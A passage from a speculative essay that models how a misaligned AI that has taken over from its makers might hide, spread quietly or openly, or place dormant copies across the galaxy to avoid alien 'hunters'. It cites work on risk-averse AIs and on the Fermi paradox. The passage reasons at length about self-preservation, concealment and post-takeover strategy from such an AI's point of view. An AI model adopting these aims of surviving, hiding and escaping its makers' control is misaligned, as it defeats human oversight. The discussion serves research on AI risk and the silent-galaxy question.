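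A shared weakness is harder to deal with, because adding settlements doesn't help. Identical copies of an AI may all have the same flaw, so one piece of hostile software could disable them all. Self-replicating attackers could also move from one settlement to the next. Messages between settlements add to both dangers, since they can carry the software and may lead attackers from one settlement to another. A settlement is safest when even the others can't locate it, but an AI that scatters copies this way can no longer give them instructions.

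## Stay home, spread quietly or spread openly

Settling more systems makes an AI harder to destroy but also harder to hide. An AI that controls its home system has three broad policies available. It can stay home and keep its technosignatures low. It can expand quietly, settling other systems but using so little power that the settlements are hard to notice. Or it can expand openly, settling them at full speed and power without concealment.

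### Three types of AI

The best policy depends on what more resources are worth to the AI. Three simple types cover most of the range:

- A proportional AI values resources in proportion to their amount, so a second star system is worth as much to it as the first. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be roughly like this.
- A satiable AI gains less from each further unit of resources, and its gains eventually level off.
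- A survival-seeker cares only about how long it keeps the ability to act. Resources matter to it only if they help it last.

Count the AI's destruction as 0 and keeping its home system as 1, and let *g* be the value of expanding successfully. If *h* is the chance of destruction at home and *x* the chance of destruction when expanding, expansion is better exactly when

(1 − *x*) × *g* > 1 − *h*.

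This resembles the hide-or-reveal rule, except that the AI has to survive to benefit from what it gains. The table shows the highest risk an AI would accept if it were completely safe at home.

| Value of expanding, compared with home | Highest acceptable chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 1% more | 0.99% |
| 10% more | 9.1% |
| Twice as much | 50% |
| Ten times as much | 90% |
| Ten billion times as much | 99.99999999% |

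The last row describes a proportional AI that could settle a tenth of the galaxy's 100 billion stars. It would give up perfect safety at home for a plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, because it values that chance as much as a million home systems, so no realistic fear of hunters would keep it at home permanently.

The first row shows a satiable AI that values the whole galaxy only 1 per cent more than home. It expands only if the added risk is no more than just under one percentage point. If it already faced a 20 per cent risk at home, it would accept a risk of up to 20.8 per cent to expand. A survival-seeker expands only if it expects to last longer by doing so, whatever the value of *g*.

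A satiable AI would also get nearly all of its small gain from expansion very early. In one standard model, such an agent values resources *w* at 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), where a larger *α* makes the gains level off sooner. If *w* counts star systems and the galaxy is worth 1 per cent more than home, *α* is about 4.6. The second system then provides 99 per cent of what the AI could gain from all 100 billion systems beyond home. The AI therefore has a slight reason to expand to a neighbouring system and almost none to fill the galaxy.

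### Which type an AI is likely to be

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend deliberately making AIs satiable by training them to approximate the formula above, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. With *α* at 0.01 per dollar, an AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. It also slightly prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Humans could therefore pay such an AI modest sums not to rebel, even if it had the wrong goals.

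An AI like this would be extremely reluctant to gamble with a whole star system. If it owned $1,000, it would bet all of it to win the universe only if the chance of losing were below about one in 22,000. If it owned $2,000, that chance would have to be below about one in 485 million.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) provides early evidence that such training can work. It describes training AI agents to be risk-averse using a written account of the character they should have, without labelled examples. The method matched or beat the alternatives it was tested against. But Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that gambles of a hundred thousand dollars are hugely different from a real chance to take over the world, and a choice about the galaxy would be even less like anything in training.

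The AI has also already displaced its makers, which is some evidence that it is not risk-averse. Suppose half of all misaligned AIs are proportional and half are strongly risk-averse, that 90 per cent of the proportional ones attempt a takeover but only 10 per cent of the risk-averse ones do, and that all attempts are equally likely to succeed. Then nine in ten of the AIs that end up in control are proportional. The evidence is weaker if the makers offered the AI nothing for cooperating, because even a very cautious AI would then have little to lose by rebelling. It is also weaker if the AI was almost sure to win.

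A cautious AI might remain cautious even if it could make many bets. Many kinds of risk-averse agent refuse a single favourable bet but accept a long enough series of them, since the wins and losses average out. Thornley and MacAskill point out that their kind of agent refuses the series too. With *α* at 0.01, it refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. It also refuses a hundred such bets together, although the hundred would lose money overall less than once in a thousand times. The same holds if a hundred copies of the agent each face one bet. An AI of this kind would therefore not become bolder just because it could spread its bets among many settlements.

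### Staying home is a concentrated bet

Staying home, which all of this might suggest is the cautious choice, leaves everything the AI has in one place. Suppose a hunter attacks every site it knows about and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys every site is 90 per cent for an AI with one site, about 35 per cent (0.9^10) for an AI with ten, and about 0.003 per cent for an AI with a hundred.

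This insurance is most useful to AIs that care least about the galaxy. In the example, one site in ten survives on average, however many there are. A proportional AI with ten equal sites expects to keep one site's worth of resources, and would be equally satisfied with a guarantee of one site. It gains nothing by dividing the same resources among more sites. If a survival-seeker counts any surviving copy as itself, having ten sites instead of one raises its chance of survival from 10 per cent to 65 per cent. A satiable AI benefits almost as much, because one surviving system gives it nearly everything it wants.

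Spreading out protects against dangers besides hunters. The first Ĝ paper, which set out the reasons for that search in 2014, argues that threats to a spacefaring species shrink as it spreads. A colony at a nearby star removes the risk of extinction from a war between planets or a disaster at the home star. Once settlements cover much of the galaxy, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts cannot destroy them all.

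### When the settlements fall together

These calculations assume that each site survives or fails independently of the others. That would be false if the sites shared a software flaw, if one captured site revealed the others, or if a weapon could copy itself.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about human settlements in *The Precipice*. War, tyranny and disease on one planet make the same things somewhat more likely on others, and he thinks a misaligned AI that affected one planet would probably affect all of them. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes him but questions the claim about AI, since hostile information can only harm a settlement that receives it. An AI could design its settlements never to receive outside messages, which would keep them safe from hostile software but also make them miss warnings and repairs.

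*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) concludes that separation protects only against specified dangers, and only if each settlement has its own reserves and means of renewal. It also shows why a new settlement is worth less than it seems. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next century, and a colony would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving it. If the colony were ready now, it would reduce the chance of losing everyone by 0.9 percentage points. If it needs thirty years to become self-sufficient, the reduction is only 0.63 points. Any danger created by building the colony must be subtracted from that figure, and for an AI afraid of hunters, the launches and construction could easily create one.

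Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that finding one colony would probably reveal the others, so an empire of 100 planets would be 100 times as observable as a single planet, "hence more vulnerable". The hundredfold figure is roughly right when each planet is very hard to find. But it doesn't follow that the empire is more vulnerable, because a hunter that finds all 100 planets would still have to destroy them all.

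Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of being found, and finding one reveals them all. The hunter then has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each site, as before, but a shared weakness may also let it destroy them all at once. The table gives the chance that the AI loses every site. In the last column, the home system has a 50 per cent chance of being found, and the other sites still have 1 per cent each.

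| Sites | No shared weakness | 1% chance of one | 5% chance of one | 5% chance of one, conspicuous home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.91% | 45% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 21% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 0.64% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

A well-hidden AI that founds a few colonies makes itself less safe. Ten sites are almost ten times as likely to be found as one, and ten are still few enough for a hunter to destroy. If the sites share no weakness, the AI needs 33 of them before it is safer than it was at home. With a 5 per cent chance of a shared weakness, no number of sites makes it safer than staying home. A half-finished expansion can therefore be the most dangerous position, and a cautious AI should stay home unless it is confident of getting well past the first few dozen sites.

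The opposite holds if the home system is conspicuous. Others will probably find it anyway, so even a few colonies help a great deal, and a 5 per cent chance of a shared weakness matters little by comparison.

### The case for spreading quietly

A civilization could expand quietly by being present in a great many star systems, using little of what it finds there, and intervening only to stop newcomers from becoming rivals. People discussing alien expansion usually picture civilizations that instead remake every system they reach, making changes that astronomers could see from other galaxies.

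*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion by machines would tend to be quiet. Automated equipment can be light and work intermittently, and if each site makes its own decisions, the machines need no galaxy-wide government or powerful interstellar signals. An observer would see scattered local oddities but no glow from whole galaxies.

A civilization might limit its expansion for reasons other than fear of hunters. Spreading thinly might make it easier to keep its own parts from growing into rivals. It might want young civilizations to develop undisturbed so that it can learn from them. It might also leave most of space alone, as states mostly do with international waters, because it expects a coalition of older powers to act against anyone who takes too much.

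The usual objection to spreading quietly is that one defiant colony could break the silence for everybody. That is a serious problem for a species with factions, but less so for copies of a single AI that share its goals and its reasons for caution. A large quiet majority could also suppress an occasional defector, although the fighting might itself be visible. Another objection is that loud expanders would move faster and take the territory first, but this isn't obvious, because a wave of small probes needs far less power than a swarm around every star, and building the swarms could slow an expander down.

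The main drawback of quiet expansion is giving up power. An AI that ran its settlements at a thousandth of full power would get about a thousandth of the use out of them. A satiable AI would lose almost nothing, because the equivalent of ten million home systems satisfies it as well as ten billion. A proportional AI would lose 99.9 per cent of what it wanted, so it should choose quiet expansion as a permanent policy only if open expansion were about a thousand times less likely to succeed.

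### Watching the neighbours

Lane agrees that a hidden civilization would send machines across the galaxy but thinks it would not want to settle there. He assumes that almost any intelligent agent will want to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goals. An advanced civilization can meet its material needs at home more easily than it can ship goods between stars. It would look to other systems for information, which weighs almost nothing. Its worst threats would come from other civilizations, so it would most need information about them.

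The result is surveillance by self-copying probes, which spread out, settle near promising planets and watch. Lane estimates that probes averaging a hundredth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy's disc in about five million years. (He counts three rounds of copying from 50 launches, which gives some 55,000 probes. Filling the disc at the spacing he describes would take more than 200,000, so he needs a fourth round.) A watcher need not attack at once, because a living planet keeps producing new biology, technology and art to study. When the planet becomes dangerous, the watcher destroys it.

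This is a plausible policy for a survival-seeker, and it suits an AI that wants to know what threats it faces. But the claim about resources doesn't hold for every AI. Lane borrows Bostrom's example of a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Such a machine can make the paperclips wherever it finds the matter, without shipping anything home. Transport costs discourage trade between the stars, but a proportional AI still has reason to use distant stars where they are.

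For an AI, a probe also differs little from a colony. A machine that can build anything, copy itself and decide when to destroy a civilization could presumably run a copy of the AI that sent it. Lane allows a few colonies as insurance but rejects a large number as too easy to trace. Yet his surveillance network would put tens of thousands of self-copying machines around the galaxy. The network is a form of quiet expansion and has some of the dangers he sees in colonies.

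### Expanding before somebody else does

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilization we met would probably be an AI and would threaten our existence. His two reasons are the dark forest argument and what he calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative. The second is that resources are finite, so civilizations that expand will outgrow and eventually overrun those that don't.

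His games add little to the first reason. In them, either side gains from destroying the other, and a strike uses no resources, never fails and provokes nobody, so striking first unsurprisingly comes out best. The second reason is more interesting here because it can apply to an AI that doesn't otherwise want to expand. Miller and Felton, whom Naudé quotes, argue that even a peaceful species should settle its neighbourhood in self-defence, because a hostile species might evolve on a distant planet and take the resources first.

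A civilization should stay small if it fears hunters but grow if it fears being overrun. Naudé recommends faster AI development and growth so that humanity can expand into the galaxy, but he also repeats a warning from Seth Baum and colleagues that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. Following both pieces of advice would require expanding quietly, or so fast that nobody had time to respond.

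Self-defence can make a satiable AI expand like a greedy one. Suppose a rival attacks anyone much weaker than itself but leaves its equals alone, as peaceful civilizations mostly did in Ou's reasoning model. Extra star systems don't make the AI safer until it is nearly as strong as the rival, when they make it much safer. An AI that wanted only to be left alone might therefore build far more than it could ever use. But as it grew, it would have to pass through a stage when it was large enough to be noticed and too weak to deter anyone.

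Naudé also cites Gale and colleagues' suggestion that artificial superintelligences may not see one another as threats, and may prefer to cooperate or keep apart. Competition for food and territory shaped human suspicion, and an AI has no such history, so it may not share human fears. But it could become just as suspicious by reasoning about what others might do, and the hiding rule requires only that a few others be hostile.

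### How the policies compare

The next table puts these arguments side by side, with invented risks of total destruction for each policy. The proportional AI values quiet expansion at 10 million home systems and open expansion at 10 billion. The satiable AI values either at 1 per cent more than its home system alone.

| Situation | Risk at home / quiet / open | Proportional AI | Satiable AI | Survival-seeker |
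|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters easily trace settlements | 5% / 10% / 60% | Open | Home | Home |
| Scattered quiet sites are hard to trace | 20% / 5% / 40% | Open | Quiet | Quiet |
| Size deters attack | 20% / 10% / 2% | Open | Open | Open |
| Open expansion is almost always fatal | 5% / 5.5% / 99.95% | Quiet | Quiet | Home |

Only the satiable AI and the survival-seeker stay home, and only when home is the safest place or close to it. The proportional AI never stays home, but it spreads quietly in the last row because quiet expansion gives it an expected 9.5 million systems or so, while open expansion gives it a 0.05 per cent chance of 10 billion, or an expected 5 million.

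Staying home and spreading quietly look much the same to a distant astronomer, which matters for the visibility objection. A fairly cautious AI could go unseen in three of these four situations, even though it spread to other stars in two of them.

### Copies and what counts as surviving

Spreading out protects an AI only if it cares about what survives. Thornley and MacAskill distinguish AIs whose copies care about one another's resources as much as their own from AIs whose copies don't care about one another at all. They use this distinction to work out whom humans would have to pay, but it matters just as much for expansion.

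If an AI that wants to survive counts any working copy as itself, every hidden copy adds to its chance of surviving. If it counts only the machine now making the decision, a copy ten light-years away doesn't help it survive. That copy is another agent with the same abilities and the same wish to survive, and it knows exactly where the original is. An AI like that should make no distant copies, though it could still move to a safer place or keep spare parts within reach.

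This question is less pressing for biological settlers, because parents commonly care about children who are not copies of them. An AI might care about copies of itself, about its goals or about neither. One that cares about its goals, like the paperclip maker, would accept being destroyed as long as some successor carried on the work.

### Colonies that change

Copies that start out identical may not stay that way. Lane warns that colonies hundreds or thousands of light-years apart would diverge and might come to fear one another, creating a dark forest of the civilization's own making. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) argues that this danger outweighs the protection colonies offer against natural disasters. Astronomers can predict those disasters, but nobody can predict how a civilization will develop over millions of years. The paper suggests that a civilization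 forced to leave its star should move everybody at once.

That advice is less convincing for an AI that fears hunters, because it can't predict them either. A fleet that carries everything also concentrates the risk again, though the paper notes that using many separate craft would reduce that risk.

The danger still grows with the number of colonies. If each has a 1 per cent chance of eventually turning on the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred will. A hostile colony could be worse than any alien hunter, because it knows where its founder is and how its founder thinks. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), a study of how settlement might spread, suggests that slow travel and communication would also isolate each settlement culturally and make civilizations less willing to invest in long programmes of expansion.

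An AI can check a copy of its software for errors bit by bit, which no society can do with its culture, and it may live long enough to see its projects finished. But a useful colony has to learn, repair itself and deal with surprises, so even a perfect copy will change, and it may change very quickly if it improves its own design. A colony 100 light-years away can change for a century before its founder sees any of it, and for another century before an order to stop arrives.

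The precautions also conflict with one another. Frequent messages and identical designs would keep colonies in agreement, but they make a network easier to trace and destroy. Varied, isolated colonies are the hardest to destroy together, but they are also the most likely to stop agreeing with one another.

How much this matters again depends on the AI. If 90 per cent of a proportional AI's colonies came to pursue other goals but left it in peace, it would still have a billion systems. A satiable AI or a survival-seeker has much less to gain from colonies, so even a small risk of creating an enemy could keep it home.

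### Sleeping and waiting

An AI can get some of the insurance without running full colonies. It could place dormant copies on cold asteroids or in the space between stars, each with enough equipment to start again. A dormant copy gives off very little heat, and if it isn't learning anything, its goals can't drift far. It could keep a small telescope pointed at the home system and wake if the usual glow disappeared, so it wouldn't need a radio link. A hunter that knew about this might imitate the glow or search for the copies, but neither would be easy.

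For a satiable AI or a survival-seeker, placing a few thousand dormant copies around the galaxy may be better than either staying home or filling the galaxy. A proportional AI would gain almost nothing from dormant copies because it wants to use the stars.

Even a proportional AI has a reason to be careful at first. Suppose it can eventually get 10 billion systems safely, or it can take a second system now at a 1 per cent risk of being destroyed. Taking the system now would gain it one system but lose it an expected 100 million, so it should refuse. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a similar effect in mathematical models of AI agents that have to stop once their resources run out. The prospect of being cut off can make them more averse to risk. A proportional AI will accept enormous risks to get the galaxy if it has to, but it shouldn't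 take even a small risk that it could avoid by waiting.

An AI also loses little by waiting. Lane suggests that a sufficiently long-lived society might treat a danger a million years away much as we treat one a century away. If the galaxy's stars shine for another ten billion years, an AI that waits a million years loses only a ten-thousandth of their light. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving open expansion from 50 per cent to just over 50.005 per cent. The AI could spend the time building telescopes, studying its neighbours and quietly placing equipment in other systems.

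A rival could change this calculation. If waiting carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half the galaxy to someone else, the AI's expected loss would be five times the value of the lost starlight. That loss would still be small enough for a modest gain in safety to justify it, so the dark forest argument can give even the greediest AI a reason to begin quietly.

### A home that others may already know about

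Staying home protects an AI only if home is a good place to hide. An AI that took over Earth could not take back the planet's oxygen signal or its old radio broadcasts. A hunter watching the planet might also become suspicious if the transmissions suddenly stopped.

Such an AI is closer to the last column of the earlier table, where a single site is lost 45 per cent of the time and a hundred sites only 4 per cent. Its safest course may be to expand at least a little, leaving Earth looking as ordinary as possible and putting its important equipment somewhere with no history.

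## What a silent galaxy says about hidden rivals

How cautious an AI should be depends on how many rivals are hiding nearby, and it can't count them. Its main evidence is that the galaxy looks empty, which would be true if everyone were hiding or if no one were there. To weigh these two explanations, the AI has to estimate how likely silence would be under each.

### How reliably everybody has to hide

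Suppose *N* AIs in our galaxy have displaced their makers, and each hides with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hide, leaving the galaxy silent, is *f*ᴺ. With 1,000 AIs and an *f* of 0.99, that chance is only about one in 23,000. For it to reach one half, *f* must be about 0.9993.

| Number of AIs | Chance of hiding needed for even odds of silence | Share that can be loud |
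|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | One in 2 |
| 10 | 0.93 | One in 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | One in 1,400 |
| 1 million | 0.9999993 | One in 1.4 million |
| 10 billion | 0.99999999993 | One in 14 billion |

The last row is less far-fetched than it looks. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that if one technological civilization arises in the galaxy each year, as optimists about life sometimes assume, about ten billion have arisen so far. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, similarly argue that self-destruction would do little to explain the silence if only 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves.

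An AI's makers would probably have sent out radio signals before it took over, but this hardly affects the calculation. Beatriz Gato-Rivera, in *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, imagines a planet whose radio programmes reached Earth for about 500 years and stopped arriving 200,000 years ago. If 1,000 civilizations each broadcast for 500 years at some point in the last five billion, the chance that any of those broadcasts is passing Earth now is only about one in 10,000.

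The calculation also treats *f* as known. Someone with no idea of its value might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that all 1,000 AIs hide is then one in 1,001, far higher than the one in 10^301 that comes from setting *f* at 0.5. Nearly all of that chance comes from values of *f* very close to 1. The dark forest argument therefore needs a reason why almost no AI would be visible.

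### Hunters who remove the loud

One possible reason for the silence is that conspicuous species tend to die out. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that something like natural selection between the stars eliminates them. The survivors could go unnoticed without having chosen to hide. Some might lack the curiosity to explore, and others might take such unfamiliar forms that nobody recognizes them as alive.

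Suppose nine AIs in ten hide, and hunters destroy 99 per cent of the rest before anyone like us can see them. The chance that we never see a given AI is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.999. With 1,000 AIs, the chance of seeing none of them is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Without the hunters it would be about 2 in 10^46. But the hunters have to be very good, because if they caught only 90 per cent of the AIs that don't hide, the chance would fall to about one in 23,000.

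Kent sees a difficulty with this explanation, because a conspicuous civilization that suddenly goes quiet may alert witnesses to its attacker. A careful predator could make the attack look like self-destruction, but witnesses would stop believing this if several neighbours seemed to destroy themselves in quick succession. If the risk of exposure deters predators, loud civilizations survive and predation doesn't explain the silence.

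Kent answers that the galaxy could contain a mixture of species. Some attack anything conspicuous, some watch for attackers, and some stay put. Even a species that wants only to hide might destroy a noisy neighbour, because the noise could attract predators. Kent claims only that evolution has "very significantly suppressed cosmic conspicuity". That is plausible for a mixed galaxy, but it would not fully explain a silent sky. If there were 1,000 AIs and none chose to hide, removing 99 per cent would still leave about ten visible.

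### One argument that convinces everybody

The formula *f*ᴺ assumes that each AI decides independently. Capable AIs that consider the same argument might instead all reach the same conclusion. Let *c* be the chance that the case for hiding is good enough to convince every one of them. The chance of silence is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*ᴺ.

With 1,000 AIs and *f* at 0.9, the second term is negligible, so the chance of silence is *c*, and it stays at *c* even with a billion AIs. Sandberg and colleagues use a formula of the same form for the possibility that astronomers are missing every civilization for the same reason. Looking at more stars soon makes up for civilizations that each happen to be invisible, but not for a shared cause of invisibility.

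Gato-Rivera's Undetectability Conjecture holds that all sufficiently advanced civilizations camouflage their planets because aggressive ones exist. Crawford objects to such explanations of the galaxy's silence because there is no reason to expect many civilizations to follow the same rule. He calls that expectation the "monocultural fallacy". His objection works well against a shared custom but less well against a shared argument, because each AI could arrive at the argument independently.

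But AIs that agree about the danger can still act differently. A proportional AI would risk its home system for even a small chance of winning the galaxy. If one AI in a hundred is proportional and eventually expands openly, *f* can't be above 0.99, even if every AI accepts the dark forest argument. A shared argument could keep proportional AIs quiet only by convincing them that open expansion is almost always fatal.

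### How silence changes the probabilities

Our galaxy may contain no other AIs, many fearful AIs that hide, or many loud AIs. We can assign these possibilities prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Silence is certain if there are no other AIs and impossible if there are many loud ones. The probabilities after observing silence then depend on how likely silence is if the AIs are fearful.

| Possibility | Before | After, if fear guarantees silence | After, if fear gives silence a chance of 0.37 |
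|---|---|---|---|
| No other AIs | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.931 |
| Many fearful AIs | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.069 |
| Many loud AIs | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each possibility by the chance of silence under that possibility, then divides by the total. If fear guarantees silence, observing silence raises the probability of fearful AIs from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.167. If the chance of silence under fear is only 0.37, the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.037/(0.5 + 0.037), or 0.069.

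The reversal happens because evidence supports a hypothesis only if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives on average. The alternatives here are an empty galaxy and a loud one, which together gave silence a chance of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Silence therefore supports the fear hypothesis only if its chance under that hypothesis was higher than 0.56. With 1,000 AIs, that requires each one to have a chance above about 0.9994 of staying out of sight, but in the mixture of hiders and hunters each one's chance was only 0.999.

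In the table, fearful AIs start out a fifth as likely as an empty galaxy, and silence either leaves that ratio unchanged or lowers it. Silence makes hidden AIs more likely overall only because it rules out loud ones, so someone who never expected loud AIs has no reason to take it as a sign of hidden ones.

### How surprising an empty galaxy would be

All this depends on the prior probability that the galaxy is empty apart from us. People often put it close to zero because they think a galaxy with so many stars must have produced another civilization. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this confidence comes from misusing the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilization stays detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew its value.

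The paper gives a simple example in which the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors are sometimes very small at once.

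The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor in the real equation. Sandberg and colleagues think current science leaves its rate uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. When they use realistic ranges for every factor, they get an average of 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but also a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The prior of 0.5 in the example is close to their estimate.

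How much silence raises these figures depends on which evidence we count. Hearing nothing from 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only to 53 per cent. The absence of galaxies that glow with waste heat raises it to 66 per cent, and the absence of settlers in our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6 per cent. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe ranges from 39 to 85 per cent, depending on the evidence.

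The highest figures depend on the assumption that we would have noticed settlers, which is false if the dark forest argument is right. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that all civilizations hide so well that we would see none of them, however many there were. By a rough calculation, the 99.6 per cent probability that we are alone then falls to about 90 per cent. Allowing for this possibility makes hidden neighbours much more likely, but still unlikely.

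This could change if biologists learned that life starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues find that silence mostly lowers estimates of how often life begins, because people know least about that factor. They say this conclusion could fail if the uncertainty about the steps already behind us shrank below about seven orders of magnitude. An empty galaxy would then be harder to explain, and hidden AIs would deserve more attention.

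### Evidence that hiders could not suppress

The galaxy would be silent whether rivals were hiding or absent, so astronomers would need evidence that hiders find hard to remove. Crawford suggests looking at planets with life, where technological species presumably evolve. If telescopes found many planets with rich life but no technology, that would hint at hidden civilizations. It would also fit a galaxy in which life is common but hardly ever develops technology.

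Crawford also suggests looking for debris. Mining asteroids produces enormous numbers of tiny fragments, and starlight gradually pushes the smallest ones into interstellar space. Some might have drifted into our solar system and settled in lunar soil. Even a civilization that carefully avoided us could not easily prevent this. A speck of manufactured alloy from another star would show that somebody had once built things in space, but not that the builders or their AI were still around.

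### Earth's long survival

Earth's survival is also evidence against hunters that destroy whatever is visible. The planet has had visible signs of life for about two billion years, and nobody has destroyed it. Suppose there were only a 0.01 chance that hunters, if they existed, would have spared a living planet. The probability of fearful AIs would then fall from 0.069 to about 0.0007, which comes from multiplying 0.069 by 0.01 and comparing the result with the 0.931 for an empty galaxy.

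The reduction applies only if hunters exist. Kent also describes a galaxy in which most or all species stay at home out of fear. Earth would always have been safe there, but with no hunters to remove loud species, silence would depend on every species making the same choice. Gato-Rivera proposes instead that a peaceful advanced civilization protects Earth as part of its territory, which would explain why aggressive civilizations have left it alone.

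A more general objection is that observers can find themselves only on planets that hunters have spared. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply this reasoning to possible disasters including "a hostile space-colonizing robot race". They argue that even if something sterilized a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, any observers would live in one that had escaped. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen. On this view, Earth's survival is no evidence against hunters, and the probability stays at 0.069.

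Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter that we could not have had different evidence. He compares two studies of a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow the diet, their not having died of heart attacks is no evidence that it works, because the researcher would have found living centenarians whether or not it did. If the researcher picks ten young people at random to follow the diet and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence for it.

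People who see a selection effect compare Earth to the centenarians. Thomas replies that life was unlikely to last this long if fatal disasters were frequent, so its survival is evidence that they are rare. This seems right if we consider only Earth. It is more disputable if there are many living planets, because some would probably survive whatever the hunters did, and observers there would reason just as we do.

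Some philosophers use a rule called self-indication, which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our position they imply. If a galaxy with hunters had a hundred times as many living planets as one without, the rule would exactly cancel the factor of 0.01. With even more living planets, it would make hunters more likely than they seemed before Earth's survival was taken into account. The rule is controversial, but anyone who accepts it should take hidden rivals more seriously than the other calculations suggest.

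Tegmark and Bostrom also put an upper limit on the danger without relying on Earth's survival. If something often sterilized whole regions of space, planets that formed late would seldom produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such events happen no more than about once every 1.1 billion years in a given region. If hunters struck about once every billion years, slightly more often than this limit allows, a planet would have only a 1 per cent chance of being spared for Earth's 4.6 billion years.

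The limit covers only hunters that take over a region and keep it lifeless. If hunters visit each planet only after life has appeared there, planets face the same risk whether they formed early or late, so we can't infer anything about these hunters from Earth's late formation. The limit also doesn't cover dangers that begin only when a species develops certain technologies.

That gap matters because hunters may ignore plants and microbes and react only to technology. Earth's billions of quiet years would then be no evidence, and the roughly one century since humans began using radio would be very little evidence. The probability of fearful AIs would stay close to 0.069. But hunters that wait for technology have much less time to stop an AI from spreading.

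### Loud civilizations in other galaxies

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life requires *n* very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all within a given time grows as that time to the power *n*. Their middle estimate for *n* is 6, so doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. Most stars will last much longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. If planets around these stars can support advanced life, nearly all such life should arise far in the future.

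"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that expanding civilizations, which it calls "grabby", will soon fill the universe and prevent anyone else from arising in the space they control, so species like ours have to appear before then. By its estimate, such civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

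We don't see expanding civilizations because they spread so fast. A civilization that expands at half the speed of light has taken only an eighth of the space from which anyone could see it. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it has taken 97 per cent of that space, which leaves very little space from which observers could still see it coming. Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that these "grabby" civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. AIs that expand visibly could therefore be common elsewhere in the universe, even though we can rule them out in our own galaxy.

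The model leaves little room for hidden civilizations. If quiet civilizations sometimes turn into loud ones, the number of loud ones limits how many quiet ones there can be. For our galaxy to have had even one other quiet civilization, fewer than about one in 10,000 of them can turn loud. The requirement grows in proportion, so 1,000 hidden AIs in our galaxy would mean that at most one in ten million ever expanded openly. That is far stricter than the one in 1,400 needed for even odds that our galaxy alone is silent, because it also takes account of all the other galaxies from which a loud civilization could have come. (These figures assume expansion at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, the limit is about one in 1.25 million.)

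People have used the model to dismiss the dark forest argument altogether, arguing that hidden civilizations must be rare. They add that hostile aliens who were expanding anyway would attack without waiting for a signal. An AI in their path would lose its star system whether or not it kept quiet.

The conclusion about quiet civilizations depends on Hanson and colleagues' assumption that such civilizations have little effect on the universe and don't stop others from becoming loud. This assumption conflicts with the dark forest argument. If hunters destroyed 99 per cent of all would-be expanders, then for one AI in ten million to succeed, only one in 100,000 would have to try. The model shows how effective hunters would have to be, in other galaxies as well as ours, but it can't rule them out.

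Hunters that sterilized every living planet they reached might explain why humans appeared so early, because they would set the same kind of deadline as grabby civilizations do. If hunters instead waited for a species to develop technology, new species could keep appearing for as long as there were habitable planets, and our early arrival would still be a puzzle.

### Hunters would need to be almost everywhere

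Once an AI begins to spread, it soon has too many settlements for anyone to reliably destroy them all. Hunters therefore need to strike early, but news of the AI can't reach them faster than light.

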